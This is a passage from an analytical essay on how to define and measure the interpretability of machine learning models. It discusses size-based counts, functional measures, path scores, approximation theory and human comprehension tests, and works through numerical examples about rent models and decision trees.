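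More recent work has not removed this problem. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) simulated data in which the target depended directly on three inputs. They fitted a GAM to those inputs, then replaced one with a related input that had no direct effect. The average error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, within the variation between repeated runs. They suggest that one stable model may be enough for automating decisions, but that people who want insight into the data should see several models that fit about equally well.

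### Lipton's objection and Räz's reply

Lipton had already raised a version of this worry about linear models, warning that their weights can look intuitive and yet depend on which inputs the developer selects and how they are prepared. In his example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes inputs such as old age.

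Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose there are 1,000 old and 1,000 young people, and vaccination halves the risk in both groups.

| Group | Vaccinated | Flu cases among them | Unvaccinated | Flu cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Young | 200 | 2 (1%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| All | 1,000 | 82 (8.2%) | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) |

A linear model whose only input is vaccination gives it a positive weight, because most vaccinated people are old. If the developer adds age as an input, the weight on vaccination becomes negative.

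Preparing the inputs differently can have a similar effect. Take the formula

rent = 400 + 12·area − 0.4·area·distance

in which distance has no separate term. If the developer subtracts 50 from every area before fitting, the same function becomes

rent = 1,000 + 12·(area − 50) − 20·distance − 0.4·(area − 50)·distance

and distance now has a weight of −20. Without an interaction, subtracting a constant would change only the intercept.

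Räz agrees that sensitivity to the choice of inputs is a real problem, but says it concerns understanding with the model, which he has set aside. He says that even when the weights are stable, we need a clear notion of what it means to understand a given function.

This reply works for the flu models, because they are two different functions and people can understand each one. It also works for the suppressor. Someone might draw a false conclusion from x₁ − x₂, but that doesn't make the function harder to grasp. To describe that mistake, we have to separate what the person knows about the function from what they believe about rents. The reply works less well for interactions, because the choice of convention affects what people say about the function itself.

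If the agent's task is to learn about the world, for example whether vaccination protects people from flu, then setting aside understanding with the model means setting aside the task. The agent can understand both flu models perfectly and still not know which weight on vaccination to rely on. Including every available input doesn't reliably solve this. Including age corrects the weight on vaccination, but in a diabetes model, including blood glucose makes a large breakfast look protective. The agent has to know something about causes to choose the inputs.

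Räz can reply that he never claimed otherwise, but his clear cases come partly from people who were thinking of this kind of task. He quotes a textbook that praises linear models for giving an "interpretable description of how the inputs affect the output". In statistics, "output" can mean either the real quantity or the model's prediction of it, and a researcher who fits a linear model to rents usually wants to learn about rents. If some people call linear models interpretable because they think the weights show how the world works, their judgment is poor evidence about functional interpretability.

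For tasks about the world, the claim that a model is interpretable to an agent must therefore also specify what the agent knows about the data and their causes. This knowledge would help with a neural network too, so a simple formula has less of an advantage here than when the task is to predict the model's output. It still has some advantage, because a surprising weight, like the negative one for asthma, can prompt people to look for an explanation that isn't in the formula. Haufe and colleagues also grant that a model with few inputs leaves fewer to investigate, although any of them could be a suppressor.

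## Can size measure interpretability?

Size is the obvious thing to measure, because nearly everyone finds a tree with two splits easier to understand than one with hundreds, and anyone can count splits. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, point out that the literature often treats a model's complexity and its lack of interpretability as the same thing. A definition based on size does well on Carnap's requirements of exactness and simplicity, and people can prove theorems about it. But it leaves out the agent and the task, so it works only if smaller models are easier to understand for almost everyone and almost every purpose.

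### Counting parts

The usual measure of size is the number of non-zero weights for a linear model and the number of rules for a rule list. For a tree, researchers count leaves, splits or all nodes, and the choice hardly matters because a tree with L leaves always has L − 1 splits and 2L − 1 nodes. Depth, the largest number of splits on the path to any leaf, is a different measure, since a tree of depth 10 can have from 11 to 1,024 leaves.

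Within one class of models, these counts agree with the clear cases, but they apply to a representation of the function, not to the function itself. Suppose the letting agency redraws the rent tree to test distance first. Within 5 km, flats over 50 square metres cost 1,250 and the rest cost 800. Further out, the larger flats cost 1,000 and the rest still cost 800. The function is the same, but the tree now has four leaves instead of three. Someone with a small flat near the centre also has to answer two questions, though only area matters. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) concludes from cases like this that the paths of a tree don't guarantee short explanations, and proposes computing explanations from which no condition can be dropped.

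One could instead count the leaves of the smallest tree that computes the function, which would give three for both versions. But a small size doesn't guarantee that people can understand a function. Consider this formula:

rent = 1,000 + 10·(remainder when area² is divided by 97)

The formula has one input and three constants, and anyone can apply it by hand. For flats of 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84 square metres, it gives 1,950, 1,620, 1,310, 1,020 and 1,720. It is simulatable but fails the qualitative test of grasping, because hardly anyone could tell without calculating whether a slightly larger flat costs more. Counting also fails to distinguish the original rent formula from the one in Z₁ and Z₂, since both have two weights and an intercept.

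### Comparing a weight with a leaf

Counts are harder to compare across model classes, because nobody has established how many leaves of a tree equal one weight in a linear model. In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) propose a common measure, decision complexity, which is the minimum number of parameters a trained classifier needs to make a prediction on a new case. They count the inputs and any intercept for a linear model, all nodes for a tree, the nodes of all the trees for a random forest (many trees that vote), and the connections for a neural network. They computed decision complexity on the COMPAS data, census income data and German credit data, and also gave their own rating of how easily a person could simulate each model.

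| Model | COMPAS | Income | Credit | Rated simulatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of depth 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 | high |
| Linear (logistic) model | 6 | 12 | 20 | medium-high |
| Tree from the standard algorithm | 779 | 5,101 | 329 | medium |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 700 | 1,300 | 2,100 | low |
| Random forest | 59,126 | 273,861 | 17,956 | low |

On the COMPAS and income data, the neural network has a lower count than the large tree, but Jo and colleagues rate the tree as easier to simulate. This mismatch probably arises because they count every node of a tree, although their definition mentions only the parameters needed for a prediction. A tree with 779 nodes has 390 leaves, and if it is balanced, a person can reach any of them by answering about nine questions, whereas the network uses all 700 of its connections for every prediction.

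One could also take the count at face value and give up the idea that trees are always easier. Lipton argues that no linear model, rule list or tree is interpretable just because of its class, and that a sufficiently large one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Here is a very compact one for the rents, with two hidden units (as in MARS, the subscript + turns negative values into 0):

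rent = 700 + 12·(area − 2·distance − 30)₊ − 10·(distance − 0.1·area)₊

For the flat of 80 square metres at 3 km, the first bracket is 44 and the second is 0, so the rent is 1,228. A tenant could work out this rent in a minute, but could not calculate it that quickly from the linear formula with 400 inputs.

Räz finds this kind of qualification reasonable but doesn't think it is a special problem for linear models or trees, because every kind of model gets harder to understand as it takes more inputs. If interpretability comes in degrees, we can say that it falls as a tree grows without deciding when the tree stops being small. He adds that a small tree, or a linear model with many zero weights, may be easy to grasp even if the data contain many inputs, because people can ignore the inputs the model doesn't use.

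Degrees of interpretability are enough to compare models within a class. But Lipton compares a deep decision tree with a compact neural network, which requires a scale that covers both.

### A vote among eleven inputs

Suppose a city certifies a flat as well equipped if it has most of the items on a list, such as a balcony, a lift and a cellar. The number of items, n, is odd, so there are no ties. With xᵢ = 1 if the flat has item i and 0 otherwise, the rule is

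certify if x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ (n + 1)/2

This is a linear threshold rule with n equal weights. A tree has to test the items one at a time. With three items, it tests the first two, and tests the third only if those results differ. The resulting tree has six leaves, like the one that *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees* (Akutsu, Melkman and Takasu, 2023) draws for this function.

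For any odd n, a tree without redundant questions has 2·C(n, k) leaves, where k = (n + 1)/2 and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. If a flat has exactly k items, the tree must check all of them before certifying it, because the flat would fail if any one were missing. Flats with different sets of k items therefore end in different leaves, so C(n, k) leaves certify. The same argument about missing items gives C(n, k) leaves that refuse. No tree for this rule can have fewer leaves.

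| Items | Weights in the linear rule | Leaves in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 11 | 11 | 924 |

The ten-feature rent model also became enormous as a tree, but there every combination of features could have its own rent. This rule has only two outputs, and its tree still grows roughly as 2ⁿ/√n. Akutsu and colleagues point out that a forest of n trees can represent the same rule if each tree tests one item and the forest outputs the majority vote. For 11 items, the forest has 33 nodes and the single tree has 1,847. This forest is much easier to understand than the tree, even though people usually regard random forests as black boxes.

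Other functions are better suited to trees. Suppose the city subsidises flats with a balcony or a garden, but not both. A tree with four leaves can compute this rule by checking for a balcony, then for a garden. No linear threshold rule can, whatever its weights w₁ and w₂. A flat with neither scores 0 and must fall below the threshold t, so t is positive. A flat with only one must reach t, so w₁ ≥ t and w₂ ≥ t. Then w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2t > t, so a flat with both would wrongly qualify. *Reliability of decisions based on tests* (2020) gives similar examples from exams. Passing students who get most items right is a linear threshold rule, while a rule that depends on whether two items match isn't linear.

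The comparison changes again if the linear model may include products, because x₁ + x₂ − 2·x₁·x₂ is 1 for exactly the flats that get the subsidy. A function's size therefore depends on which building blocks are allowed. De Colnet and Marquis, in *On Translations Between ML Models for XAI Purposes*, compare trees, forests, neural networks and several logical languages. For every pair, they establish whether every classifier of the first type can be translated into the second with at most polynomial growth in size.

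A natural response is to define a function's size as the size of its shortest representation in any form that the agent can read. This gives a sensible size for the 11-item rule, since people can read it as a vote. But the definition now depends on the agent, and it still needs a way to compare sizes across forms. For example, the rent formula and the rent tree score 3 and 5 by decision complexity, but 3 and 9 by the textbook's penalty for MARS.

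### Measuring the function instead

Molnar and colleagues avoid the exchange rate by measuring the predictor function itself, so that their measures apply to any model. They propose three.

The first measure is the number of inputs the model uses. For each input, an algorithm replaces the input's value in sampled cases with another value from the data, and counts the input as used if any output changes.

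The second is interaction strength. For each input, the algorithm averages how the output changes over small steps of that input and adds up the averages, which gives a curve for the input's separate effect. Let g(x) be the sum of these curves and the average output f₀. Interaction strength is then the share of the function's variation that g misses:

IAS = Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f₀)²

IAS is 0 for an additive model. For the rent tree, suppose that flats are large or small and near or far, and that all four combinations are equally common. The tree gives 1,250 for large near flats, 1,000 for large far ones and 800 for small ones. The best additive approximation is off by 62.5 for each combination, and IAS is about 0.11. If nine out of ten flats are large, IAS falls to about 0.06 for the same tree. The measure therefore depends on the data as well as the function, as do the effects that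 functional ANOVA assigns.

The third measure is the complexity of the curves. The algorithm approximates each curve with just enough straight segments to account for 95% of its variation, then counts the parameters needed, which is 1 for a straight line. It averages these counts, giving more weight to inputs with larger effects.

Two of their test datasets show how these measures behave. One was used to predict the temperature at which materials become superconducting, and the other contained measurements of abalone, a shellfish.

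| Model | Data | Inputs used | Curve complexity | Interaction strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | superconductors | 81 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| Tree of depth 2 | superconductors | 3 | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| Random forest | superconductors | 81 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| Linear | abalone | 8 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| Tree of depth 2 | abalone | 1 | 3.0 | 0.02 |
| Random forest | abalone | 8 | 1.7 | 0.30 |

A tree of depth 2 has at most four leaves, so it is easy to read. Yet on the superconductor data it has nearly as much interaction as a forest, and on the abalone data its curve is more complex than the forest's. (The abalone tree uses only one input, so it can't contain an interaction, and its measured interaction strength of 0.02 must be an approximation error.) Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that short trees can score badly because the measures ignore a model's structure, and that IAS combines interactions between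 two inputs with interactions between many. A full decomposition separates them. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) decomposes x₁ + x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₂x₃x₄ and finds that x₁ has only an effect of its own, x₂ and x₄ have only interactions, and x₃ has both.

These measures can reveal simplicity that a parameter count misses. One model in a test on white wine quality was a support vector machine, which normally computes its output by comparing a case with many stored examples. It used all 11 inputs but had a curve complexity of 1 and no measured interaction, so it behaved like a linear model. Someone who knew this could replace it with a short formula. The short trees are the opposite case, because people understand them through a diagram that the measures don't take into account.

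### Scoring the steps of an explanation

Two models can have the same number of parts and still differ in how easy they are to explain. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people read models piece by piece. It defines an interpretable step as a small change to a model, such as changing one weight or splitting one leaf. An interpretable path is a sequence of these steps that starts from the simplest model, for example one whose weights are all zero. The length of the shortest path to a model equals the standard measure of its size, which is the number of non-zero weights for a linear model and the number of splits for a tree.

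But other things matter besides length. Bertsimas and colleagues describe two trees that classify 50 irises by species. Both have three splits and a depth of 2, and both misclassify two flowers. The first split separates the species quite well in one tree but badly in the other, so a person who hears the second tree explained has to wait for the later splits before it makes sense.

They work this out with numbers for a linear model of children's ages:

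age = 2.12·height − 0.94·weight

Both inputs are on a standardised scale, and they are strongly correlated. The model's average squared error is 0.25. If one introduces the height term first, the error after that step is 1.13. If one introduces the weight term first, it is 4.74, which is worse than the 2.04 for having no terms at all. Older children usually weigh more, so a model that contains only a negative weight for body weight is nonsense. (Like the heating charge, body weight helps only as a correction to another input.)

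A path's score is a weighted sum of the errors c₁, c₂, … after each step:

L = γ·c₁ + γ²·c₂ + … + γᴷ·c_K

A lower score means a more interpretable model, and a model gets the score of its best path. The user chooses γ, which determines how much early steps matter compared with later ones. A greedy path chooses the most accurate model available at each step. In the example, the greedy path has a better first step and a worse second one.

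| Path | Error after step 1 | Error after step 2 | Score, γ = 1 | Score, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height, then weight | 1.13 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 36.3 |
| Weight, then height | 4.74 | 0.25 | 4.99 | 72.4 |
| Greedy | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 43.2 |

Starting with body weight is worse than starting with height whatever γ is, because no step is better and one is much worse. Bertsimas and colleagues require any acceptable score to rank such a path as worse. The ranking of the other two paths reverses at a γ of about 5. As γ grows without limit, the score reduces to counting steps, and as γ approaches zero, the score favours greedy paths. Once γ is fixed, we can compute the "price of interpretability", which is the accuracy lost by choosing a more interpretable model.

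It is better to ask whether a model's first few parts already give a good rough version of it than just to count its parts. But Bertsimas and colleagues judge the rough version by its error on the data, which confuses how easy a model is to understand with how accurate it is. By their score, "every flat costs 9,500" is less interpretable than "every flat costs 950", because it fits the rents worse. Yet both are constant functions, which are as easy to understand as a function can be. Comparing each intermediate model with the final model instead of with the data could fix this. The score would then show how quickly an explanation approaches what the model does, although someone would still have to choose γ.

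### Approximating with a small tree

A small decision tree may approximate a function that is too complicated to read. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) defines this kind of approximation for functions with yes-or-no outputs. The trees may use only simple questions from a set chosen in advance. A tree's error is the probability that its output differs from the function's on a case drawn from some distribution, and its complexity is its depth.

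A function is approximable if, for every distribution and every error above zero, some finite tree does at least that well. It is uniformly interpretable if there is also a limit on the depth that depends only on the permitted error and not on the distribution. (Plain interpretability is slightly weaker, because the limit has to hold only once the permitted error is small enough, and how small may depend on the distribution.)

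Suppose a subsidy covers every flat within 5 km of the city centre, and a decision tree uses map coordinates to predict which flats are covered. If the tree can only test whether a flat lies east of some north–south line, it can't approximate the rule, because it treats all flats on the same north–south line alike. If it can test which side of any straight line a flat is on, it can approximate the circle with a polygon. But no fixed number of sides is enough for every distribution of flats, since the flats could be concentrated in the gaps between the polygon and the circle. Now suppose that no flats lie between 5 and 5.5 km from the centre. A regular octagon drawn around the circle extends only 5.41 km from the centre, so a tree with eight tests can classify every flat correctly, wherever the other flats are.

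Bressan and colleagues prove that only three cases are possible, provided that the permitted questions are simple in a technical sense (bounded VC dimension, which questions about straight lines have). Either trees can't approximate the function, or they can but no limit on depth holds, or one constant depth is enough for every distribution and every permitted error. So there are no intermediate cases in which the necessary depth grows slowly for some functions and quickly for others.

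The proof has two cases, depending on whether trees of some fixed depth can always do slightly better than guessing. If they can't, one can mix the difficult distributions into a single distribution on which every proposed limit fails. If they can, a vote among a fixed number of such trees correctly classifies every case in a sufficiently large sample. One then turns the vote into a single tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first, a copy of the third to each leaf of the result, and so on.

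This is the sort of general result Carnap had in mind when he asked for fruitfulness. It also holds for many other measures of size, including the number of parts in a logical circuit. But "interpretable" here means only that the depth has some limit, which may be far beyond what a person can follow. With n yes/no inputs, a tree that tests every input can compute any function exactly, so the definition counts every such function as uniformly interpretable, including a neural network with 1,000 yes/no inputs. The 11-item rule qualifies with a depth of 11, although its tree has 924 leaves.

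The size of the tree also depends heavily on which questions are permitted. If one of them can be how far a flat is from the centre, the subsidy rule needs only one question and leaves no gap. The theory assumes that people understand the questions. And when the tree is only approximate, a tenant who understands it may still be wrong about the original function in their own case.

### Four dimensions

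Räz draws a different lesson from the variety of measures. He identifies four dimensions along which interpretability varies:

- It falls as the number of inputs grows.
- It rises as the model gets smaller, for example when someone prunes a tree.
- It falls as the effects of single inputs become less linear.
- It falls as interactions involve more inputs or take more complicated forms.

These dimensions rank one model above another when it does better on at least one of them and worse on none. The rent formula ranks above the version with 400 inputs, which is larger and otherwise no simpler. It also ranks above a GAM with the same two inputs, because its effects are straight lines and the GAM's are curves. Deep neural networks score low on all four dimensions.

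If each of two models is simpler on a different dimension, the dimensions don't show which is more interpretable. In the wine test, the support vector machine used 11 inputs, with straight-line effects and no interactions. One of the trees used only four inputs but had a curve complexity of 2 and an interaction strength of 0.2. The two were about equally accurate. Molnar and colleagues leave such choices to the user. Their search returned 27 models with different compromises between error, inputs, curves and interactions.

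People can plot an interaction between two inputs but not one between four. Räz still rejects defining an interpretable model as one without interactions among more than two inputs, because even small trees can break that rule. Suppose a flat costs 1,400 if it is over 50 square metres, within 5 km of the centre, and has both a balcony and a lift, and 1,000 otherwise. A tree with five leaves can compute this four-input interaction. Räz argues that such a tree remains interpretable because its interactions are of a very simple kind. But he doesn't say how to measure the complexity of an interaction, so this dimension, his fourth, is less exact than the number of inputs. Model size on its own has a problem too, since the 11-item rule is small when written as a vote but large when written as a tree.

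Any single score has to say how much of one dimension is worth how much of another. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), a survey, describes a formula that combines the number of pieces of information in the input and output with the extent of their interaction into one number between 0 and 1. Such a formula always returns an answer, but the answer depends on the weights. Suppose we score the wine models by

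a·(inputs used) + b·(curve complexity) + c·(interaction strength)

and count lower scores as more interpretable. With a = 1, b = 1 and c = 10, the support vector machine scores 12 and the tree 8. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = 20, they score 15 and 16. Both sets of weights respect every ranking on which the three measures agree. The price of a knot in MARS raised the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

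Räz concludes that a single degree of interpretability may be hard or even impossible to obtain, but this is too pessimistic if someone specifies a task. A wall 2 metres high and 9 metres long is lower but longer than one 4 metres high and 5 metres long, so we can't rank them by size until we know what the ranking is for. The second needs more paint, because its area is 20 square metres instead of 18, while the first needs more tape around its edge, 22 metres instead of 18. Each task gives us a reason to combine height and length in a particular way. Similarly, a task such as calculating rents or finding errors could give us a reason to weight a model's inputs against its interactions, for instance by how much each slows people down. Those weights would hold for that task and those people, and there might still be no overall degree of interpretability.

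### Where to draw the line

A yes-or-no definition also needs a threshold, which Räz takes to presuppose a single degree of interpretability. Strictly speaking, it doesn't, because one could set a separate limit for each dimension, such as at most seven inputs and at most eight leaves. But separate limits also involve trade-offs. They exclude a linear model with eight inputs, however simple it is otherwise, and admit a model that only just meets every limit.

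No number of leaves or inputs is a natural cutoff for interpretability. Lipton grants that a reasonable time to work through a model is subjective, but thinks human limits narrow the range to several orders of magnitude. That is precise enough to classify the rent formula as interpretable and a network with a billion weights as uninterpretable, but it leaves a wide range of models in between unclassified.

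People set useful thresholds, such as speed limits, to serve a purpose, even where there is no natural boundary. A city might require that tenants can work out at least 19 of 20 rents correctly in five minutes. The 19 is still a convention, but the city can defend it by saying how many mistakes it will tolerate. It could defend a limit of twelve leaves only by showing that tenants start to make too many mistakes with thirteen.

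## Can interpretability be defined by what people can do with a model?

A city that requires tenants to get 19 of 20 rents right is limiting people's mistakes rather than the number of leaves in the tree. One could define interpretability by such a test, so that a model is interpretable to the extent that people succeed at some task after studying it. Researchers have had a definition of this kind since 2017, and the idea behind it goes back to the 1980s.

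### Michie's three criteria

In 1988, the AI pioneer Donald Michie set out three criteria for machine learning. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also outputs what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as rules. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches people what it has learned, and they then perform better than people who have studied only the training data. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts most modern machine learning at the weak level, including AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go.

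The strong criterion concerns only the form of the output, so a tree with hundreds of splits meets it as easily as the rent tree. The ultra-strong criterion concerns the output's effect on people, which "turns explanation into an empirical question" (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). Researchers long had no way to answer that question. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues recount that definitions of machine learning from the 1990s tended to mention only predictive accuracy, because researchers could easily measure accuracy but not comprehensibility.

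### A comprehension test for programs

Muggleton and colleagues borrowed their solution, which they had first published in 2017, from the tests in which schoolchildren read a passage and answer questions about it. Their participants read a logic program, which is a set of rules such as "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y". Inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning, produces such programs from examples. The comprehensibility of a program P to a population S, written C(S, P), is the result of this procedure:

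1. Take people from S.
2. Let each of them study P briefly, then take it away.
3. Ask them to use P to classify new cases, drawn at random from the cases P applies to.
4. Compute the proportion each person classifies correctly, and average these proportions.

This fills in every term of the claim that a model is interpretable to some degree for an agent and a task.

| Term | Muggleton and colleagues' definition |
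|---|---|
| Model and representation | the program P, as written |
| Agent | people from the population S |
| Task | classifying random new cases from memory after brief study |
| Degree | mean accuracy |

Because P is a written program, two programs that compute the same function can have different scores. The definition also fits the clearest cases, since people would score close to 100% on "every flat costs 950" and badly on a large neural network. (For models that output numbers, one would have to say how close an answer must be to count as correct.)

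Taking the program away is questionable because it makes the test partly one of memory. A table that lists the rents of 400 kinds of flat is easy to use when it is on the desk, but hopeless from memory. Lipton's notion of simulatability lets people keep the parameters in view, so the table would do well on it. Muggleton and colleagues didn't strictly follow their own wording, since in their first experiment the program appeared again on the page with the first question.

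When cases are drawn at random, rare ones barely affect the score. A tenant could score 100% on the rent formula without seeing a flat for which it gives a negative rent. Because the task is only to work out outputs, the formula in Z₁ and Z₂ should score about as well as the original, even though its weights mean nothing to anyone.

### Rules that people can follow but not find

The first experiment compared different programs for the same relation. In it, 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in the programming language Prolog studied programs for four family relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. For each program, they answered seven questions, such as whether the relation holds between two given people. The relation was always labelled p, so the students had to work out what it was. In one condition, the researchers also replaced "father" and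 "mother" with q1 and q2.

Some of the programs contained an extra relation, p1, which meant "parent". Learning systems can invent relations like this to make a program shorter, but don't give them meaningful names. Without p1, the great-grandparent program needs eight rules, one for each sequence of fathers and mothers over three generations. With p1, it needs only three rules: two to define p1 and one to apply it three times in a row.

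In general, p1 didn't raise the scores, as it should have if shorter programs were always easier to understand. The researchers found a possible benefit only for great-grandparent, when the names were meaningless and the students didn't have to name p until after the questions. That effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

Students who could say what p meant scored higher, though being able to answer the questions may have helped them find the name. The ancestor program is short but recursive, meaning it defines an ancestor partly in terms of ancestors. Only 32 students named it correctly, and students scored lowest on it.

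The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion. The researchers disguised the grandparent relation as invented chemistry, in which certain pairs of substances were "exothermic", and recruited 43 students. Of these, 22 first tried to work out the rule from examples. Thirteen wrote down an answer. One got it right, and the researchers left that student out of the scores. The other 21 in this group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the comprehension test. They then saw four rules that a program called Metagol had learned, and averaged 5.24 on an equivalent test. A second group of 21 students saw the rules without trying to find them first and averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

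Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. It shows that people can apply a relation they were unable to discover, but the size of the improvement is less clear. Five of the seven questions were yes-or-no, so tossing a coin would get 2.5 of them right on average, more than the students who had seen only examples scored. Those students may have answered "don't know", as students could in the first experiment. The rules added about 2.7 points compared with coin-tossing, rather than the 3.5 they added compared with those students.

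### When explanations do harm

Michie's criterion asks whether an explanation improves performance, but an explanation can also make it worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) define the explanatory effect as a difference:

E = (accuracy after studying the explanation) − (accuracy after studying only the examples)

The explanation is beneficial if E is above zero and harmful if it is below.

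The researchers tested this with a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned these rules into text and pictures. The rule for winning in two moves, for instance, is to create two pairs and leave the opponent with none. A pair is two marks in a line whose third place is empty. The rule for winning in three moves builds on this one and has seven parts when written out.

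The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, all with middling scores at the start. Half saw explanations and half saw only which moves were correct. The explanations made no difference for wins in one move and helped for wins in two moves (p = 0.028). For wins in three moves, the two groups started out level, but the group with explanations got worse after reading them (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues account for this pattern with what they call a cognitive window, which has two limits. One concerns learning the rules. They assume that people learn by searching through the possible programs, so a longer program is harder to find. The number of possible programs is

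mⁿ · p^((1 + j)n)

where n is the number of rules, m the number of templates for a rule, p the number of predicates (named properties or relations) and j the largest number of conditions in a rule. In the game, m is 4 and p and j are both 2, so each extra rule multiplies the possibilities by 32. There are 1,024 possible programs with two rules, about a million with four and 34 billion with seven. Above some limit, which depends on the group of people, they expect an explanation to do harm because people learn only part of it.

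The other limit is that an explanation doesn't help if using it takes as much mental work as solving the problem with basic knowledge of the game. Ai and colleagues estimate this work by running the program and counting the symbols it handles. This limit would explain why the rule for winning in one move didn't help, since it only tells players to make the move that wins.

The evidence for the window is thin. The researchers set the limit on learning by looking at how much of the three-move rule participants could describe in writing. They then used that limit to explain why performance on the same rule had fallen, so the experiment didn't test the limit on new data. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, perhaps because many participants already knew the game.

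Still, the explanatory effect, E, can't itself be the definition of interpretability. Suppose a tenant sees ten flats that all cost 950. They will predict 950 for the next one with or without the rule "every flat costs 950", so E is zero for one of the most interpretable models possible. C(S, P) avoids this problem because it measures how well people do with the model, not how much the model improves their performance.

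### Real tasks, simplified tasks and proxies

Classifying cases from memory is only one of many tasks people might do with a model. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to people in terms they understand. This definition doesn't say what it takes to understand something, so the paper specifies interpretability mainly through its three levels of evaluation.

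In application-grounded evaluation, real users do a real task. Doctors might diagnose patients with a model's help, or city officials might audit the letting agency with the rent formula in front of them. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one, such as predicting a model's output or saying how an input would have to change to produce a different output. Lay people can often take part, which makes these studies cheaper. In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers use a formal proxy instead of human participants, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights.

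Muggleton and colleagues' test is human-grounded. An application-grounded test is closer to what users care about, but people can succeed at it without understanding the model. Like Krishnan's auditor, the officials could run the model on thousands of flats without looking at the formula.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate after someone has validated them, for example in experiments with people. On this view, a count of leaves is a prediction about how people would perform with a tree, not a rival definition of interpretability. The prediction is only as reliable as the evidence that people do worse with more leaves. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend that researchers' claims match their type of evaluation, so someone who has only counted leaves can claim to have found a smaller tree, but not one that doctors will find easier to use.

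### Guessing

Accuracy can be high without any understanding. Suppose the city subsidises flats whose predicted rent is below 1,000, and 10% of flats qualify. Three people are given the rent formula and then say whether each of a series of flats qualifies. Anna ignores the formula and always answers no. Ben has learned it but gets one flat in ten wrong, both among those that qualify and among those that don't. Carla recognises only half of the flats that qualify but never accepts one that doesn't.

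| Participant | Score on random flats | Score if half the flats qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 50% |
| Ben | 90% | 90% |
| Carla | 95% | 75% |

On random flats, Anna does as well as Ben, and Carla does better than both. Muggleton and colleagues' definition requires random cases, so it has this problem whenever one answer is much more common than the other. A balanced test shows the differences, but it doesn't draw its cases at random from the domain. One could instead keep the random cases and compare each score with 90%, the best score possible by always giving the same answer.

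People can also guess a model's outputs from what they know about the world. Someone who knows the housing market may predict an accurate model's rents quite well without having seen the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed an experiment to prevent this. Their participants predicted the outputs of neural networks, one of which classified film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers balanced the test between cases the network had got right and cases it had got wrong, so a participant who judged the reviews correctly would agree with the network only half the time.

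Participants first studied examples without explanations and predicted the network's output for new cases. They then saw the same examples with explanations and predicted again. The researchers kept the explained examples separate from the test cases in this task because an explanation can give away the answer.

With these controls, few of the five explanation methods helped. One that did was LIME, which approximates a complicated model near a single input with a small linear model. It raised participants' accuracy on income data by about 11 percentage points, from a baseline of 71%. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped, which is a good reason to test people instead of asking them whether they understand.

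However, a baseline causes a problem for constant functions. For "every flat costs 950", the best constant answer is always right, so nobody can beat it. If interpretability were the amount by which people exceed the baseline, constant functions would score zero. The baseline is therefore better treated as part of the test than as part of the definition. It shows whether a high score is evidence that someone has understood the model. For a constant function, a high score is hardly any evidence, because a person who has understood it behaves the same as a person who always gives the same answer.

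### One program, many scores

A score can depend on the order in which people are taught, as well as on the program and the population. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), Ai, Langer and colleagues taught people to put fruit in order of weight with a balance scale. Some participants learned to merge two ordered rows before learning to sort a whole row, and others learned to sort first. Everyone saw the same training material, but among the 79 people in the analysis, those who learned merging first were significantly better at sorting (p = 0.001). Explanations of merging had no significant effect on the scores.

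Study time should matter too, and "brief" doesn't specify how much. Suppose tenants do better with the rent tree after one minute of study and better with the rent formula after ten. Which model is more comprehensible then depends on when the researcher tests them. The remedy is to state the conditions in the definition, including the study time, the teaching and the page layout, much as chemists give a boiling point at a stated pressure. But a definition with many conditions supports fewer general statements, which makes it less fruitful in Carnap's sense.

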